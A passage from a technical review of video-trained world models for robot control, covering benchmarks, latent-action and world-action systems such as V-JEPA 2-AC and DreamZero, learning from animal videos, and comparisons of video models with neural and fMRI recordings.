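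The benchmark has 609 examples of robots handling objects. It gives a video generator the first image and an instruction, then scores the resulting video on 22 measures. For long-horizon planning, it breaks the instruction into a graph of steps that depend on one another, then averages the percentage of steps the video gets right and the percentage of the task it completes. The best generator scored 17.27 out of 100 on this measure. More detailed instructions improved most of the other scores but hardly changed this one.

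Kling, a commercial generator, had the best score for physical consistency, 68.02. The score is inflated because it averages twelve measures, including two of camera steadiness on which Kling scored close to 100. Without those two, its average is 61.8. In the paper's worked example, Kling also kept the scene still and ignored the task, which avoids many physical errors.

The last test used an inverse dynamics model trained only on recordings of real robots. The model converted each generated video into movements, and a real arm carried them out on nine tasks.

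| Generator | Physical consistency | Long-horizon planning | Success on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kling | 68.02 | 2.50 | 9.88% |
| Hailuo | 66.72 | 17.27 | 2.47% |
| WoW-cosmos2 | 66.18 | 12.27 | 18.52% |
| WoW-wan | 63.75 | 9.32 | 40.74% |
| CogVideoX | 63.30 | 4.55 | 0% |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 60.56 | 13.41 | 8.64% |
| Wan2.1 | 59.66 | 7.95 | 0% |
| Cosmos-Predict1 | 59.05 | 8.10 | 0% |

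Three of the eight video models never succeeded on the robot, and three more succeeded less than one time in ten. Hailuo's videos had the best overall score and were among the best at fooling the 13 people asked to tell real clips from generated ones, but the model almost always failed on the robot. WoW-wan, the most successful on the robot, ranked only fourth in both physical consistency and planning.

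WoW-wan is a version of Wan with additional training on robot data. It scored 40.74% against 0% for plain Wan2.1, which suggests that the extra training made the difference. The comparison should be discounted a little because Fan and colleagues come largely from the team that built the WoW models, the inverse dynamics model comes from the same earlier work, and the nine tasks come from their own laboratory's data. A model trained on similar footage would produce videos that are easier for the inverse dynamics model to interpret, so some of the zeros may reflect an unfamiliar-looking robot arm more than impossible physics. The generators are also old by the standards of December 2026, and how well the newest ones would do is unknown.

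### Watching without acting

The main objection to all of this is that a model that only watches may confuse causes with correlations. Suppose that half the cups in a set of household videos are sturdy and half are delicate, and that the two kinds look the same on camera. The owners know which is which, so they grip the sturdy ones firmly and the delicate ones lightly, and no cup ever breaks. In the videos,

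$$p(\text{crack} \mid \text{firm grip}) = 0.$$

A robot that concluded that firm grips are safe would be wrong. If a firm grip breaks a delicate cup one time in five, a robot that grips every cup firmly will find that

$$p(\text{crack} \mid do(\text{firm grip})) = 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1.$$

The $do$ is the usual notation for an action that someone takes regardless of the circumstances, rather than one that happens to occur in the data. No amount of extra footage of the same households would help, but a single day of picking up cups might.

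Garrido and colleagues note that V-JEPA predicts "only as an observer", and suggest that an agent may have to handle objects to learn how they interact. Pezzulo and colleagues argue for active learning on similar grounds. But the surprise tests do not show that passive learning is the cause of the model's failures. Garrido and colleagues also point out three limitations that a better passive model could overcome: collisions are rare in the training videos, the model sees only three or four seconds at a time, and it sees too few frames per second to follow fast contact.

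Video is also less passive than the objection assumes, because it usually shows people acting, and they act for many different reasons. Guests who did not know which cups were delicate would sometimes grip one too firmly and break it, and a model trained on videos of them could learn the risk from their mistakes. Whether YouTube contains enough such videos is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between cups and surgical instruments.

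A more practical reply is to add actions after a model has learned from video. Assran and colleagues did this with their 62 hours of robot video. Hristov and colleagues tested whether three other world models use the actions they take as input. When each model was given the wrong action but the outcome stayed the same, its prediction error rose. The tests were simple simulated tasks, but they show that a model built on features learned from watching can come to depend on what the agent does. Changing the colours also raised the error, so the models were still sensitive to appearance.

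### Force and touch

Cameras also don't record force, so a safe grip and a dangerous one can look the same on video, and no amount of footage will supply the missing force measurements.

Force leaves visible traces. A fingertip flattens, and a block that is hit harder slides further. In one *Principia* test, two identical balls roll down a ramp from different heights and hit two identical blocks, and the block struck by the faster ball should go further. The score depends only on whether the order is right, so a generator that moved both blocks at random would be right about half the time. The best of the six generators scored 0.074, and Veo 3.1 scored 0. Scores this low suggest that most of the clips did not show a usable collision. Current generators therefore still have much to learn about the force that is visible in video, and the lack of touch is not yet what limits them. The lack of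 touch matters sooner for robots, and some engineers have begun to add touch sensors to models that learned from video.

### Movement as a subject of its own

In *Grounding Intelligence in Movement*, Segado, Parodi and colleagues (2025) do not expect scaling up video models to teach them how the physical world works. They want researchers to build models of movement deliberately, as others have built models of language. In their examples of failure, generated people turn their necks through 180 degrees or float upwards after a fall. When they asked the video generators of 2025 for high-fives and for someone stumbling over a rock, the results were very poor. These tests were informal, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used.

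They argue that movement has a simple structure that is hard to see in pixels. The basic layout of the skeleton has lasted for hundreds of millions of years, and muscles vary little within a species. The positions of a few dozen joints describe a movement with far fewer numbers than a video does, and they mean much the same thing for a person and a dog. A handshake and a tremor may look alike on video, but a doctor needs to tell them apart, which takes precision in millimetres and milliseconds and some knowledge of the context.

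Segado and colleagues propose pooling existing data from separate fields, including motion capture, wildlife cameras, recordings of muscle activity, and more than 2,500 hours from accelerometers worn on people's wrists. The models would have to obey the mechanics of bodies, work across species, and take account of the surroundings and of what the person or animal is trying to do. Some of the data would include forces, and the researchers report that models trained with a penalty for wrong forces already generate more realistic bodies. The main obstacle they describe is that every field stores its recordings in a different format.

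Scaling has helped video models with physics, but unevenly. In *Principia*, the 14-billion-weight version of Wan2.2 averaged 0.419, while the 5-billion-weight version averaged 0.205. NVIDIA's Cosmos improved from 0.148 to 0.199 when it grew from 2 to 14 billion weights, but it got worse at bouncing balls. Two families of models are too few to show where the trend leads.

There is also some tension in the proposal, because it depends on general computer vision. Segado and colleagues write that estimating an animal's pose from ordinary video was long the bottleneck, and that computer vision has effectively solved it. Large vision models trained on broad collections of images did much of that work. A model of movement would probably predict how a hand approaches a cup better than a video generator does. It would be less useful for predicting how the tea moves, because tea has no skeleton to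 track, or whether the porcelain will break.

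## Turning video models into robot control

A video of someone passing a fragile cup shows where the hand went and what happened to the tea. It contains no motor commands, so even a perfect prediction of the next frame would not tell a robot how far to turn its wrist. Recordings that pair pictures with commands are scarce, and most exist because people have steered robots by remote control. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) pooled 23 public collections and got 6,692 hours of them, less than one per cent of the video that V-JEPA 2 learned from. The recordings came from 12 kinds of robot and encoded actions in 26 ways.

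Researchers therefore try to learn as much as they can from plain video, and use the recordings with commands to connect that learning to a particular robot. The four main ways of doing this differ in where they use the commands.

### Generating a video of the finished task

In the most direct method, a video generator takes a camera image and an instruction and produces a clip of the robot doing the task. An inverse dynamics model then works out the action between each pair of frames, and the robot carries out those actions. Only the inverse dynamics model needs training data with motor commands, and that data can come from any movement, even aimless movement, because the model's output doesn't depend on the task.

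UniPi, from 2023, worked this way. It did badly on CALVIN, a simulated test in which a robot arm receives five instructions in a row in a setting it has not trained in. *W2A* (Zhang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) reports that UniPi completed the first instruction 56% of the time and all five 4% of the time. One weakness is that an inverse dynamics model converts a clip into commands even when the clip shows something impossible. In WoW-World-Eval, several generators made convincing videos but almost never got a real robot to succeed. Another weakness is that the scene can change while the generator is still working.

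A 2025 system called mimic-video keeps the two stages but doesn't need a finished picture. Its developers adapt a video model to robot footage, then train an action decoder on the video model's internal features. Zhang and colleagues report 91.6% success for it on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, with no robot commands beyond those in the benchmark's demonstrations. Each prediction still took more than a second.

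### Latent actions

A latent action is a short code for whatever changed between two frames. A model can learn such codes from any video, and researchers translate them into motor commands afterwards. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LaWAM*, do it in four steps:

1. An encoder takes the features of the current frame, $u$, and of a frame slightly later, $u_T$, and outputs a code $z$.
2. A decoder $D$ takes $u$ and $z$ and tries to reconstruct the later frame's features. Training reduces the error $\lVert D(u, z) - u_T \rVert^2$.
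3. A policy learns to predict $z$ from the current image and the instruction, because at run time there is no later frame to look at.
4. A last network learns from robot recordings to produce the motor commands that lead from $u$ to the predicted $D(u, z)$.

The first two steps use no instructions, and the codes come from the images alone, except that the position of the robot's hand serves as an extra signal to make the codes describe movement and not just changes in appearance. Chen and colleagues trained these steps on about 3,000 hours of robot video and 1,500 hours of first-person video from people.

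The easiest way for $z$ to help reconstruct the later frame is to contain a copy of it, including the leaves outside the window, which would make it useless as an action. Designers prevent this by limiting how much information $z$ can hold. An, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models*, argue that such limits also restrict what the code can teach the policy. Their system, NAVA-WAM, has no separate code. They freeze the part of the network that handles video and train the part that will later produce actions, using only the error in predicting future frames. The action part receives the future frame mixed with noise, so it cannot simply copy that frame.

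Latent actions can improve a robot policy or make it worse, depending on what the code describes. In *What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained policies to predict latent actions on half of their examples and real actions on the other half. A policy trained only on real actions completed all five CALVIN instructions 70.3% of the time. The rate was 42.1% with codes based on raw images and 77.0% with codes based on the features of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model.

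### Searching for actions that lead to a goal

The methods so far go from a desired future to an action. V-JEPA 2-AC (for "action-conditioned"), by Assran and colleagues, instead predicts the future from an action. They froze the V-JEPA 2 encoder and trained a new predictor with about 300 million weights on the 62 hours of robot recordings. Each action is seven numbers that give the changes in the hand's position, its tilt, and how far the gripper is open. Given the current features $z_k$, the hand's state $s_k$ and a series of actions, the predictor $P$ outputs the features of the resulting scene. This is a world model, though it returns a single prediction instead of a probability for each outcome.

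To use it, a person supplies a picture of the goal. The system encodes that picture as $z_g$ and looks for the actions whose predicted result comes closest to it:

$$(a_1^*, \dots, a_T^*) = \arg\min_{a_1, \dots, a_T} \big\lVert P(a_1, \dots, a_T;\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \big\rVert_1 .$$

It draws 800 random candidates, uses the model to predict where each would lead, keeps the best, and draws new candidates around those. After ten rounds, the robot carries out the first action, takes a new picture, and starts again.

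Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. The arms picked up and moved a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 65%. Octo, an earlier robot policy that they trained on the full version of the same data set, succeeded in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box. But V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose each action. A search that used NVIDIA's Cosmos video generator as the world model took four minutes per action and never completed the task.

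The researchers also had to try several camera positions for V-JEPA 2-AC before they found one that worked, because the model has to infer from the picture which way "left" is for the robot. For moving an object, they supplied two intermediate pictures as well as the final one. A goal picture is also a poor way to specify gentle handling, because a cup the robot held gently and one it nearly crushed look the same once they are on the table.

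In October 2026, Zholus and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Assran's, scaled the idea up in RoboJEPA. They trained it on about a hundred times as many hours of robot data, and its largest predictor has 8 billion weights. They tested it on a real arm, giving it only a picture of the final goal.

| Model | Goal given as | Grasp | Lift an object | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion weights | Picture | 60% | 30% | 21% |
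| RoboJEPA, 8 billion weights | Picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |

The two π models are vision-language-action models from the company Physical Intelligence. Zholus and colleagues present them as context more than as rivals, since the goals took different forms. They suspect that π0.5 never lifted the object because the word "lift" is rare in its training data, which consists mostly of picking things up and putting them down. Rare words aren't a problem for a search towards a picture, because the goal isn't stated in words.

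The more useful result is that RoboJEPA's prediction error $L$ falls predictably with the amount of computation used in training, $C$:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\alpha - \gamma \ln C}.$$

Here $A$, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are fitted constants, and $E$ is the error that remains however much computation is used. A curve fitted to models with up to 2 billion weights closely predicted the errors of the larger ones. In simulation, skills appeared in a consistent order. Models could move the hand to a given position after about $10^{20}$ training operations, but no model could push an object towards a target until about $10^{22}$. In tasks that involved holding objects, models with fewer than 2 billion weights often opened the gripper by accident and dropped them.

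More computation alone will not improve the models much further, because the largest are already close to the floor $E$. Training on longer predictions lowered that floor. Planning still takes several seconds, even when split across several processors.

### Predicting video and actions together

A world-action model removes the search. It predicts future video and the robot's actions together, so the actions come out directly. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, introduced the best-known example, DreamZero, from NVIDIA. If $o$ is what the robot has observed, $o'$ the video to come, $a$ the actions and $g$ the instruction, the model learns

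$$p(o', a \mid o, g) = p(o' \mid o, g)\; p(a \mid o, o').$$

The first factor on the right is a video generator and the second is an inverse dynamics model, the same two parts as in UniPi. DreamZero trains them as one network, which makes the actions match the video more closely. It starts from Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion weights that already provides most of the first factor.

At each step, DreamZero receives the last few seconds of camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the instruction. It outputs the next 1.6 seconds of video along with the motor commands. While the robot moves, the network computes the next stretch, using real images in place of the ones it had predicted so that errors don't build up. The first version needed 5.7 seconds for each prediction. Ye and colleagues cut that to 0.15 seconds, or about seven predictions a second, on two of NVIDIA's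 GB200 data-centre processors. Much of the gain came from training the model to predict the actions while the video was still mostly noise. But on a table-clearing task, the fast version completed 74% of the work, compared with 83% for a version that took 0.35 seconds.

The model trained on about 500 hours of recordings of one two-armed robot, collected in 22 homes, shops, offices and other places. It was then tested in new places with new objects. On ten tasks absent from the training data, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, it completed 39.5% of the work on average. The best vision-language-action model completed 16.3%, even though it had first trained on thousands of hours of other robot data. On familiar tasks, the two models completed 62.2% and 27.4%.

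These scores give credit for partial progress. Ye and colleagues also counted complete successes on a different robot, where DreamZero finished 22.5% of unfamiliar tasks, compared with 12.5% for GR00T N1.6, another NVIDIA model, and 7.5% for π0.5. Most of DreamZero's failures began in the video it generated, because the robot did what the video showed. Video generators' weakness in physics therefore directly limits robots of this kind.

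### What the two families start with

Vision-language-action models learn from still images and text before they learn from robot data, so they are good at linking words to what they refer to. Ye and colleagues mention an earlier model that could move a can of Coke to a picture of Taylor Swift, because it had learned from the web what Swift looks like and from robot data how to move a can. Such a model would fail to untie a shoelace if its robot data included no shoelaces, since still images don't show how laces move. A world-action model learns first from video of things moving, so it should do better on unfamiliar movements.

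The advantage is real but smaller than the DreamZero results suggest. After training on dozens of hours of a single task, such as folding shirts or clearing tables, DreamZero and the pretrained vision-language-action models did about equally well. An and colleagues, a separate team at Meta, found that in ordinary tabletop trials on a real arm, DreamZero succeeded 66.7% of the time, π0.5 53.3%, and their own NAVA-WAM 93.3%. All these tests use π0.5, from 2025. Its successor, π0.7, released in April 2026, plans with generated pictures of intermediate goals, so the two families are beginning to merge.

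The systems are hard to rank on LIBERO. Chen and colleagues compared several systems on the same type of processor, and Zhang and colleagues did the same for the systems in the last two rows.

| System | What it predicts at run time | LIBERO success | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Actions | 96.9% | 0.22 s |
| Cosmos Policy | Video and actions | 98.5% | 1.41 s |
| LingBot-VA | Video and actions | 98.5% | 4.48 s |
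| Fast-WAM | Actions | 97.6% | 0.49 s |
| LaWAM | Features of one future frame, then actions | 98.6% | 0.19 s |
| mimic-video | Video features, then actions | 91.6% | about 1.2 s |
| W2A | Actions | 95.9% | 0.055 s |

Cosmos Policy, from January 2026, turns a Cosmos video model into a robot policy with few changes to its architecture. It also estimates how valuable each predicted future is, so it can choose between plans. It scores 98.5%, only slightly above π0.5's 96.9%, and takes more than six times as long as π0.5 to make each prediction.

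LIBERO has become too easy to show which approach is best, since it tests policies on tasks they have practised. LIBERO-Plus changes the lighting, camera angle, layout and other details. *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fast-WAM's success rate falls from 97.6% on LIBERO to 49.7% on LIBERO-Plus, while that of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, falls from 94.4% to 53.6%. With the camera moved, both succeed less than 17% of the time. V-JEPA 2-AC also had trouble with camera position, so neither pretraining on video nor pretraining on text has solved that problem.

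### Whether predicting video helps the policy

World-action models differ from competing models in size, data and starting point, so a higher score doesn't show that predicting video was the cause. Shen and colleagues isolated the effect of predicting future frames in October 2026. They gave every policy the same number of training examples and used each example to train the policy to predict either actions or features of a future frame. If predicting those features were only a distraction, the policies that used half their examples for it would have done worse.

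Policies that also learned to predict the future mostly did better than those trained only on actions. On LIBERO, a policy trained only on actions scored 96.5%, while policies that split their examples evenly between actions and prediction scored between 97.3% and 98.2%. On CALVIN, the policy that predicted V-JEPA 2 features completed all five instructions 76.0% of the time, against 70.3% for actions alone. But when only a quarter of the examples went to actions, every policy that predicted future features did worse on LIBERO than a matching one trained only on actions. The comparison used equal numbers of examples, but computing time may have differed.

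In most world-action models, the video part receives either no actions or only noisy guesses at them, so it learns what usually happens next. Su, Lin and colleagues also trained their model, OneWM, on examples in which it receives the true actions and has to predict the result. This raised the success rate on LIBERO-Plus from 53.4% to 59.3%, and on RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, from 28.3% to 36.7%. Learning to choose actions also made the predicted video more accurate. But when too large a share of the examples had known actions, success on LIBERO-Plus dropped to 38.0%.

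OneWM only partly answers the objection that a model trained by watching mistakes correlations for causes, because demonstrators still chose the actions it learned from for their own reasons.

If a video model helps mostly during training, the robot may not need it afterwards. Zhang and colleagues tested this with W2A. They adapted a Cosmos video model to robot footage, took its internal features, and compressed them to the 482 dimensions that held about 99% of the variation. They then trained a small action model from scratch, while also training its features to match the compressed ones. At run time they discarded the video model. The action model needs 55 milliseconds per prediction and about 6 gigabytes of memory. It scored 95.9% on LIBERO, compared with 84.4% without the matching step, so the benefit of the video model lasted after it was removed.

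On a real robot arm, with 50 demonstrations for each subtask, W2A folded towels in 76.7% of trials, cleared tables in 63.3% and plugged in a USB connector in 50%. OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model from 2024, succeeded in 50%, 26.7% and 20%. Zhang and colleagues caution that a model without the video part may handle objects that move in unfamiliar ways less well.

Chen and colleagues have some evidence for that worry. They tested real robots on clearing a table in eight steps. LaWAM, which still predicts one future frame's features at run time, finished the whole job in 42% of trials. Fast-WAM, which learns from video but predicts only actions at run time, finished it in 6%. The two systems differ in other ways, so the result isn't conclusive. There is good evidence for predicting video during training, and predicting something about the future at run time seems to matter more as tasks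 get longer.

### A robot that learned from wild animals

All these systems learned from people and robots. In the experiment closest to what Zador and colleagues are calling for, Chane-Sane, Roux and colleagues used clips like those in nature documentaries to teach a four-legged robot to move (*Reinforcement Learning from Wild Animal Videos*, December 2024).

The researchers used the videos to train a classifier to judge which behaviour each clip showed. They did not try to recover motor commands from the clips, which would have been hopeless for an animal with a different number of legs from the robot. The clips came from Animal Kingdom, a collection of about 30,000 videos of 850 species, including birds, insects and reptiles. The researchers kept the 8,791 that showed exactly one of four behaviours: keeping still, walking, running or jumping.

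They then put a model of the robot, a Solo-12, into a physics simulation with a virtual camera following it. When they told the robot to walk, its reward was the probability that the classifier gave to "walking" for the last eight camera frames:

$$r_t = f(\text{frames}_t, \text{"walking"}).$$

Every skill used the same formula with a different word, so no one had to write a reward for each skill or record a movement for the robot to copy. General limits on joint angles and motor torques kept the movements physically possible, and a minimum time in the air for each foot stopped the robot from sliding along. Training took less than four hours on one graphics card.

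The policy worked on the real robot outdoors without further training. The robot stood still, trotted forwards over uneven ground and jumped on the spot. In simulation it jumped about 18 centimetres and walked at about 23 centimetres a second, though speeds varied widely between training runs. Running was the weakest skill. The robot ran a little faster than it walked, but it never had all its feet off the ground. On the real robot, the two gaits looked much alike.

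In some failed training runs, the robot made walking movements with two of its legs but stayed in place, and the classifier still scored this as walking. Any embodied Turing test that relies on a classifier faces the same risk, because a classifier that works well on behavior that wasn't trained to satisfy it can fail once a system has trained against it.

So a clip of a spider walking can help teach a four-legged robot to walk, which is good evidence that some of what an animal does carries over to a very different body. The variety of the videos mattered here too. Half of them were enough, but with only a quarter the robot no longer learned to run or keep still. The four skills here are still far from a squirrel's, and Chane-Sane and colleagues acknowledge that other learning methods produce more agile robots. The large systems of 2026 have mostly taken their extra video from people handling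 objects, which suits robot arms.

### Touch and force

None of the systems above senses touch. They receive camera images and, in many cases, the robot's joint positions. Their outputs don't specify force either. V-JEPA 2-AC's commands set how far the gripper opens, and DreamZero's commands are changes in joint position.

The cup shows why this matters. Two fingers that each press with force $N$ can hold a cup of mass $m$ only if friction supports its weight:

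$$2 \mu N \ge m g,$$

where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction between finger and porcelain and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.4. An empty cup of 300 grams needs at least 3.7 newtons from each finger, and the same cup with 250 grams of tea in it needs 6.7. From the side, a camera records the same picture in both cases.

When a robot controls its gripper's position, the force on a cup depends on how far the fingers try to close past the cup's surface. If the gripper behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, an error of one millimetre changes the force by 2 newtons. Ye and colleagues say that DreamZero struggles with tasks that need precision finer than a centimetre, such as inserting a key. Engineers can cap the gripper's force, but someone has to choose the cap, and one that suits a full mug may be too high for a thin cup.

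Some of this is easy to fix in principle. Ye and colleagues chose the name "world-action model" over "video-action model" partly to leave room for models that predict touch or force. Getting the data is harder because the million hours on YouTube contain no force readings, whereas an animal senses force every time it picks something up.

### Recovery from mistakes

Animals try again when they fumble, but robots that learn from demonstrations often lack this skill because demonstrators seldom fumble on purpose. *WAM-RL* (Qian, Chi and colleagues, 2026) let a world-action model practise in simulation. The video part trained on recordings of its own successful attempts, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original features. The action part received a reward when the actual outcome resembled the one the video part had predicted.

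After this practice, the video part more often predicted a second attempt following a failed grasp. The robot's success rate on a set of object-handling tasks rose from 68% to 82%, compared with 78% when only the action part was trained. On a longer task, watering plants, the rate went from 19% to 22%, a gain too small to mean much. Practice of this kind is active learning, which most of the other arm systems described here lack. Their training data came from people steering the robots, so even the recordings with commands captured someone else's experience rather than the system's own.

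Most robustness tests change the scene before a trial starts, not during it. Even that lowers success rates sharply. When Chen and colleagues added coloured lights to the room, LaWAM's success rate at clearing the table fell from 42% to 24%, and π0.5's fell from 28% to 10%. While watching the robot, Zholus and colleagues noticed that their larger models recovered from mistakes more reliably than the smaller ones, which moved more smoothly but adapted less well, though they did not measure this. A benchmark that knocked an object out of the gripper partway through a trial would show more about how well models recover.

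### Long tasks

Small error rates add up over a long job. If LaWAM's eight steps were equally difficult and independent, a 42% chance of finishing would mean a success rate of

$$0.42^{1/8} \approx 0.90$$

per step. Ninety per cent sounds respectable for one object, but a household job can easily have thirty steps, and at that rate a robot would finish such a job about 4% of the time. OneWM gives a similar picture for unfamiliar work. On RoboCasa365's multi-step tasks that were absent from training, it succeeded 7% of the time, which was still the best result in the comparison. π0.5 scored 1.2%.

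Memory is part of the problem. DreamZero works from about six seconds of video, so if the robot put a cup in a cupboard ten seconds ago, nothing in its input shows where the cup went. Ye and colleagues suggest either a much longer memory or a separate planner above the policy, as in Figure's robots. A rat that has explored a maze once does better than this without an external planner.

### New bodies

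Moving a policy to a different robot used to require collecting a new data set. Ye and colleagues adapted DreamZero to a second two-armed robot with 55 recordings, about 30 minutes of data. The robot could then follow instructions about objects that were not in those recordings, including pumpkins and teddy bears. They also trained the original model on video of nine unfamiliar tasks, without any motor commands. Its average progress on the tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3% with 12 minutes of video of people doing them, and to 55.4% with 20 minutes of video of the second robot. The standard errors are between 8 and 10 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

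Both robots had two arms and simple pincer grippers, which made the transfer easier. Ye and colleagues expect robots with more joints to need more practice, because more combinations of movements can produce the same picture. RoboJEPA learned from 12 kinds of robot at once, but it uses a separate input layer for each robot's commands, so a new robot would need its own layer. A growing animal, by contrast, keeps walking as its body continuously changes.

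## Video models as models of the brain

The video models that guide robot arms are also useful to neuroscientists. Researchers can read all of a network's internal activity and compare it with activity in part of an animal's brain as the animal watches the same video. If the two are closely related, the network is a candidate theory of that part of the brain; otherwise, the mismatch may show how to improve the next network.

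In the lecture *Using Embodied Agents to Reverse-Engineer Natural Intelligence* (2026), Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, explains how a trained network can be a theory of the brain. The network's architecture stands for the brain's circuits, its training objective for the behaviour the animal needs, its data for the animal's surroundings, and its learning rule for both natural selection and learning during life. Researchers can vary these parts and see which version best predicts the activity of real neurons.

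### Scoring a model against a brain

The usual comparison takes four steps:

1. Researchers show an animal or a person a set of videos, each several times, and record the responses of neurons, or of small patches of brain in the case of functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen.
2. They run the same videos through the model, keep its weights fixed, and save the features that one layer produces.
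3. For each neuron, they use some of the videos to find the weighted sum of features that comes closest to its responses.
4. They use those weights to predict the neuron's responses to the remaining videos, and correlate the predictions with the recordings.

If $x_i$ is the list of features for video $i$ and $y_i$ is the neuron's response, the weights $w$ minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

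The second term penalises large weights. Without it, the fit would be nearly meaningless, because the features often outnumber the videos. One recent study fitted 6,004 features to 1,000 videos. With that many features, a model without the penalty could reproduce almost any set of responses exactly.

A neuron never responds in quite the same way twice, so even a perfect model could not predict every recording. Researchers estimate this limit, the noise ceiling, by splitting the repeats into two halves and correlating the average responses. Each half contains only half the data, so they adjust the correlation $r$ upwards to $\rho = 2r/(1+r)$. The score is then

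$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathrm{corr}(\hat y, y)}{\sqrt{\rho_{\text{neuron}}\;\rho_{\text{map}}}},$$

where $\hat y$ is the prediction and $\rho_{\text{map}}$ measures how well the predictions agree when researchers fit the weights to each half separately.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two halves of a neuron's recordings correlate at 0.47, so $\rho_{\text{neuron}}$ is 0.64, and that $\rho_{\text{map}}$ is 0.81. The denominator is then 0.72. A model whose predictions correlate with the recordings at 0.36 scores 0.36/0.72 = 0.5, which means it accounts for only a quarter of the variation that a perfect model could explain. Other studies divide the explained variation by its ceiling, so scores from different papers are often not comparable.

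### The ball behind the screen

In *Neural Foundations of Mental Simulation*, Nayebi, Rajalingham and colleagues (2023) presented their work as a response to Zador and colleagues' call for AI as grounded in the physical world as animals are. They asked how the brain predicts what will happen next in a scene. Their recordings came from two monkeys playing Mental-Pong, a game of intercepting a ball with a paddle. The ball is visible for a little over a second, then hidden behind a screen for about 0.9 seconds. The recordings covered 79 starting positions and 1,889 neural units in the dorsomedial frontal cortex, where earlier work had found activity that tracks the hidden ball.

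The researchers compared 41 models, none of which had trained on the game. Some predicted the pixels of the next frame. Others represented a scene as ten object "slots" and predicted how the slots would change. The rest combined a large, frozen pretrained vision model with a small recurrent network that learned to predict the next frame's features. The recurrent network trained on Physion, a set of about 16,000 simulated scenes of objects falling, rolling, colliding and draping. For Mental-Pong, each model received seven frames of the visible ball, then continued from its own predictions while the ball was hidden.

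| What the model predicts | Match to the monkeys' neurons |
|---|---|
| Pixels (FitVid, SVG) | 14–25% |
| Object slots (C-SWM) | 14–23% |
| Features of still-image models, such as CLIP and DINOv2 | 30% at most |
| Features of the video model VIP | 7–18% |
| Features of the video models R3M and VC-1 | 46–49% |
| Nothing: the last visible frame's R3M or VC-1 features | 25% and 19% |
| *For comparison:* the ball's true position | 51% |
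| *For comparison:* its true position and velocity | 61% |

The percentages are noise-corrected correlations, so the best models explain roughly a quarter of the explainable variation. Their performance depended on both the features and the prediction step, since R3M and VC-1 scored about half as high or lower without a prediction network. Models that tracked the hidden ball more accurately tended to match the neurons better, with a correlation of 0.70 across models. FitVid, a pixel predictor, predicted that the ball would stand still.

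R3M, VIP and VC-1 were all built for robots and learned from first-person video of people doing things. Nayebi and colleagues conclude that primates' mental simulation looks like prediction in a feature space that is useful for embodied AI in general. VIP complicates this conclusion because it matched the monkeys poorly despite being built for robots and trained on first-person video. It has the same architecture as R3M and learned from the same number of frames from the same collection of videos, so the two differ mainly in their training objective.

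The pixel predictors did much better in the human test. People watched the beginning of a Physion scene and judged whether a red object would touch a yellow one. They were right 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. FitVid and SVG came closest to human accuracy, at 61 to 63%, and their errors were also the most like people's. Across models, success on this task was not significantly related to success at tracking the ball in Mental-Pong. The pixel predictors had trained end to end on the same eight kinds of scene, and their skill evidently did not transfer to a new environment. Only VC-1 with a prediction network matched both the monkeys' neurons and people's judgements reasonably well, though it did not reach the ceiling on either. All the models did worst on draped cloth.

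The comparison is not entirely fair to the pixel predictors. Training FitVid on Physion alone took eight high-end processors nearly a month, so training it on more video was impractical, whereas the pretrained models had already learned from millions of frames. The amount of data cannot fully explain the results, though, since DINOv2 did poorly despite training on 142 million still images.

Because the ball's position and velocity together predicted the neurons better than either did alone, Nayebi and colleagues recommend building features that represent each object and its motion separately, and that distinguish the viewer's own movement from the movement of things. V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot planner that Assran and colleagues released two years later, has the same basic design as the best models in this comparison, but its developers supported it with robot trials rather than brain recordings.

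### Larger comparisons

More recent studies use fMRI, which is much coarser than recordings from neurons but covers the whole visual cortex. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 image and video models with fMRI recordings from ten people watching more than a thousand three-second clips. The V-JEPA 2 models scored highest overall, which, like the monkey results, favours models that predict features of video. But several very different models came close, including CLIP, which learned to pair still images with captions, and VGGT, which learned to estimate the three-dimensional layout of a scene.

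*Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex* (Bang, Chung and Kim, September 2026) used the same recordings to test whether the brain's responses look more like a prediction than a description of what is on the screen. Helios, a video generator, took each three-second clip and generated the next second. The study then predicted the brain responses from two sets of numbers: the compressed clip that enters the network, and the network's internal features for the second it was generating. The features of the future second uniquely explained 22% of the explainable variation, both sets explained another 11%, and the compressed clip uniquely explained none.

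That comparison is lopsided because it sets a raw input against the best of many layers in a large network. Bang and colleagues also made a fairer one with Wan 2.1, the generator Helios was made from. They gave Wan a noisy version of the clip people had watched to restore. Its features explained 30.1% of the explainable variation, compared with 33.4% for Helios's features of the future. Both explained 24.0% in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision. The gap was widest in areas that respond to motion, where Wan's features explained 36.3% and Helios's explained 43.6%.

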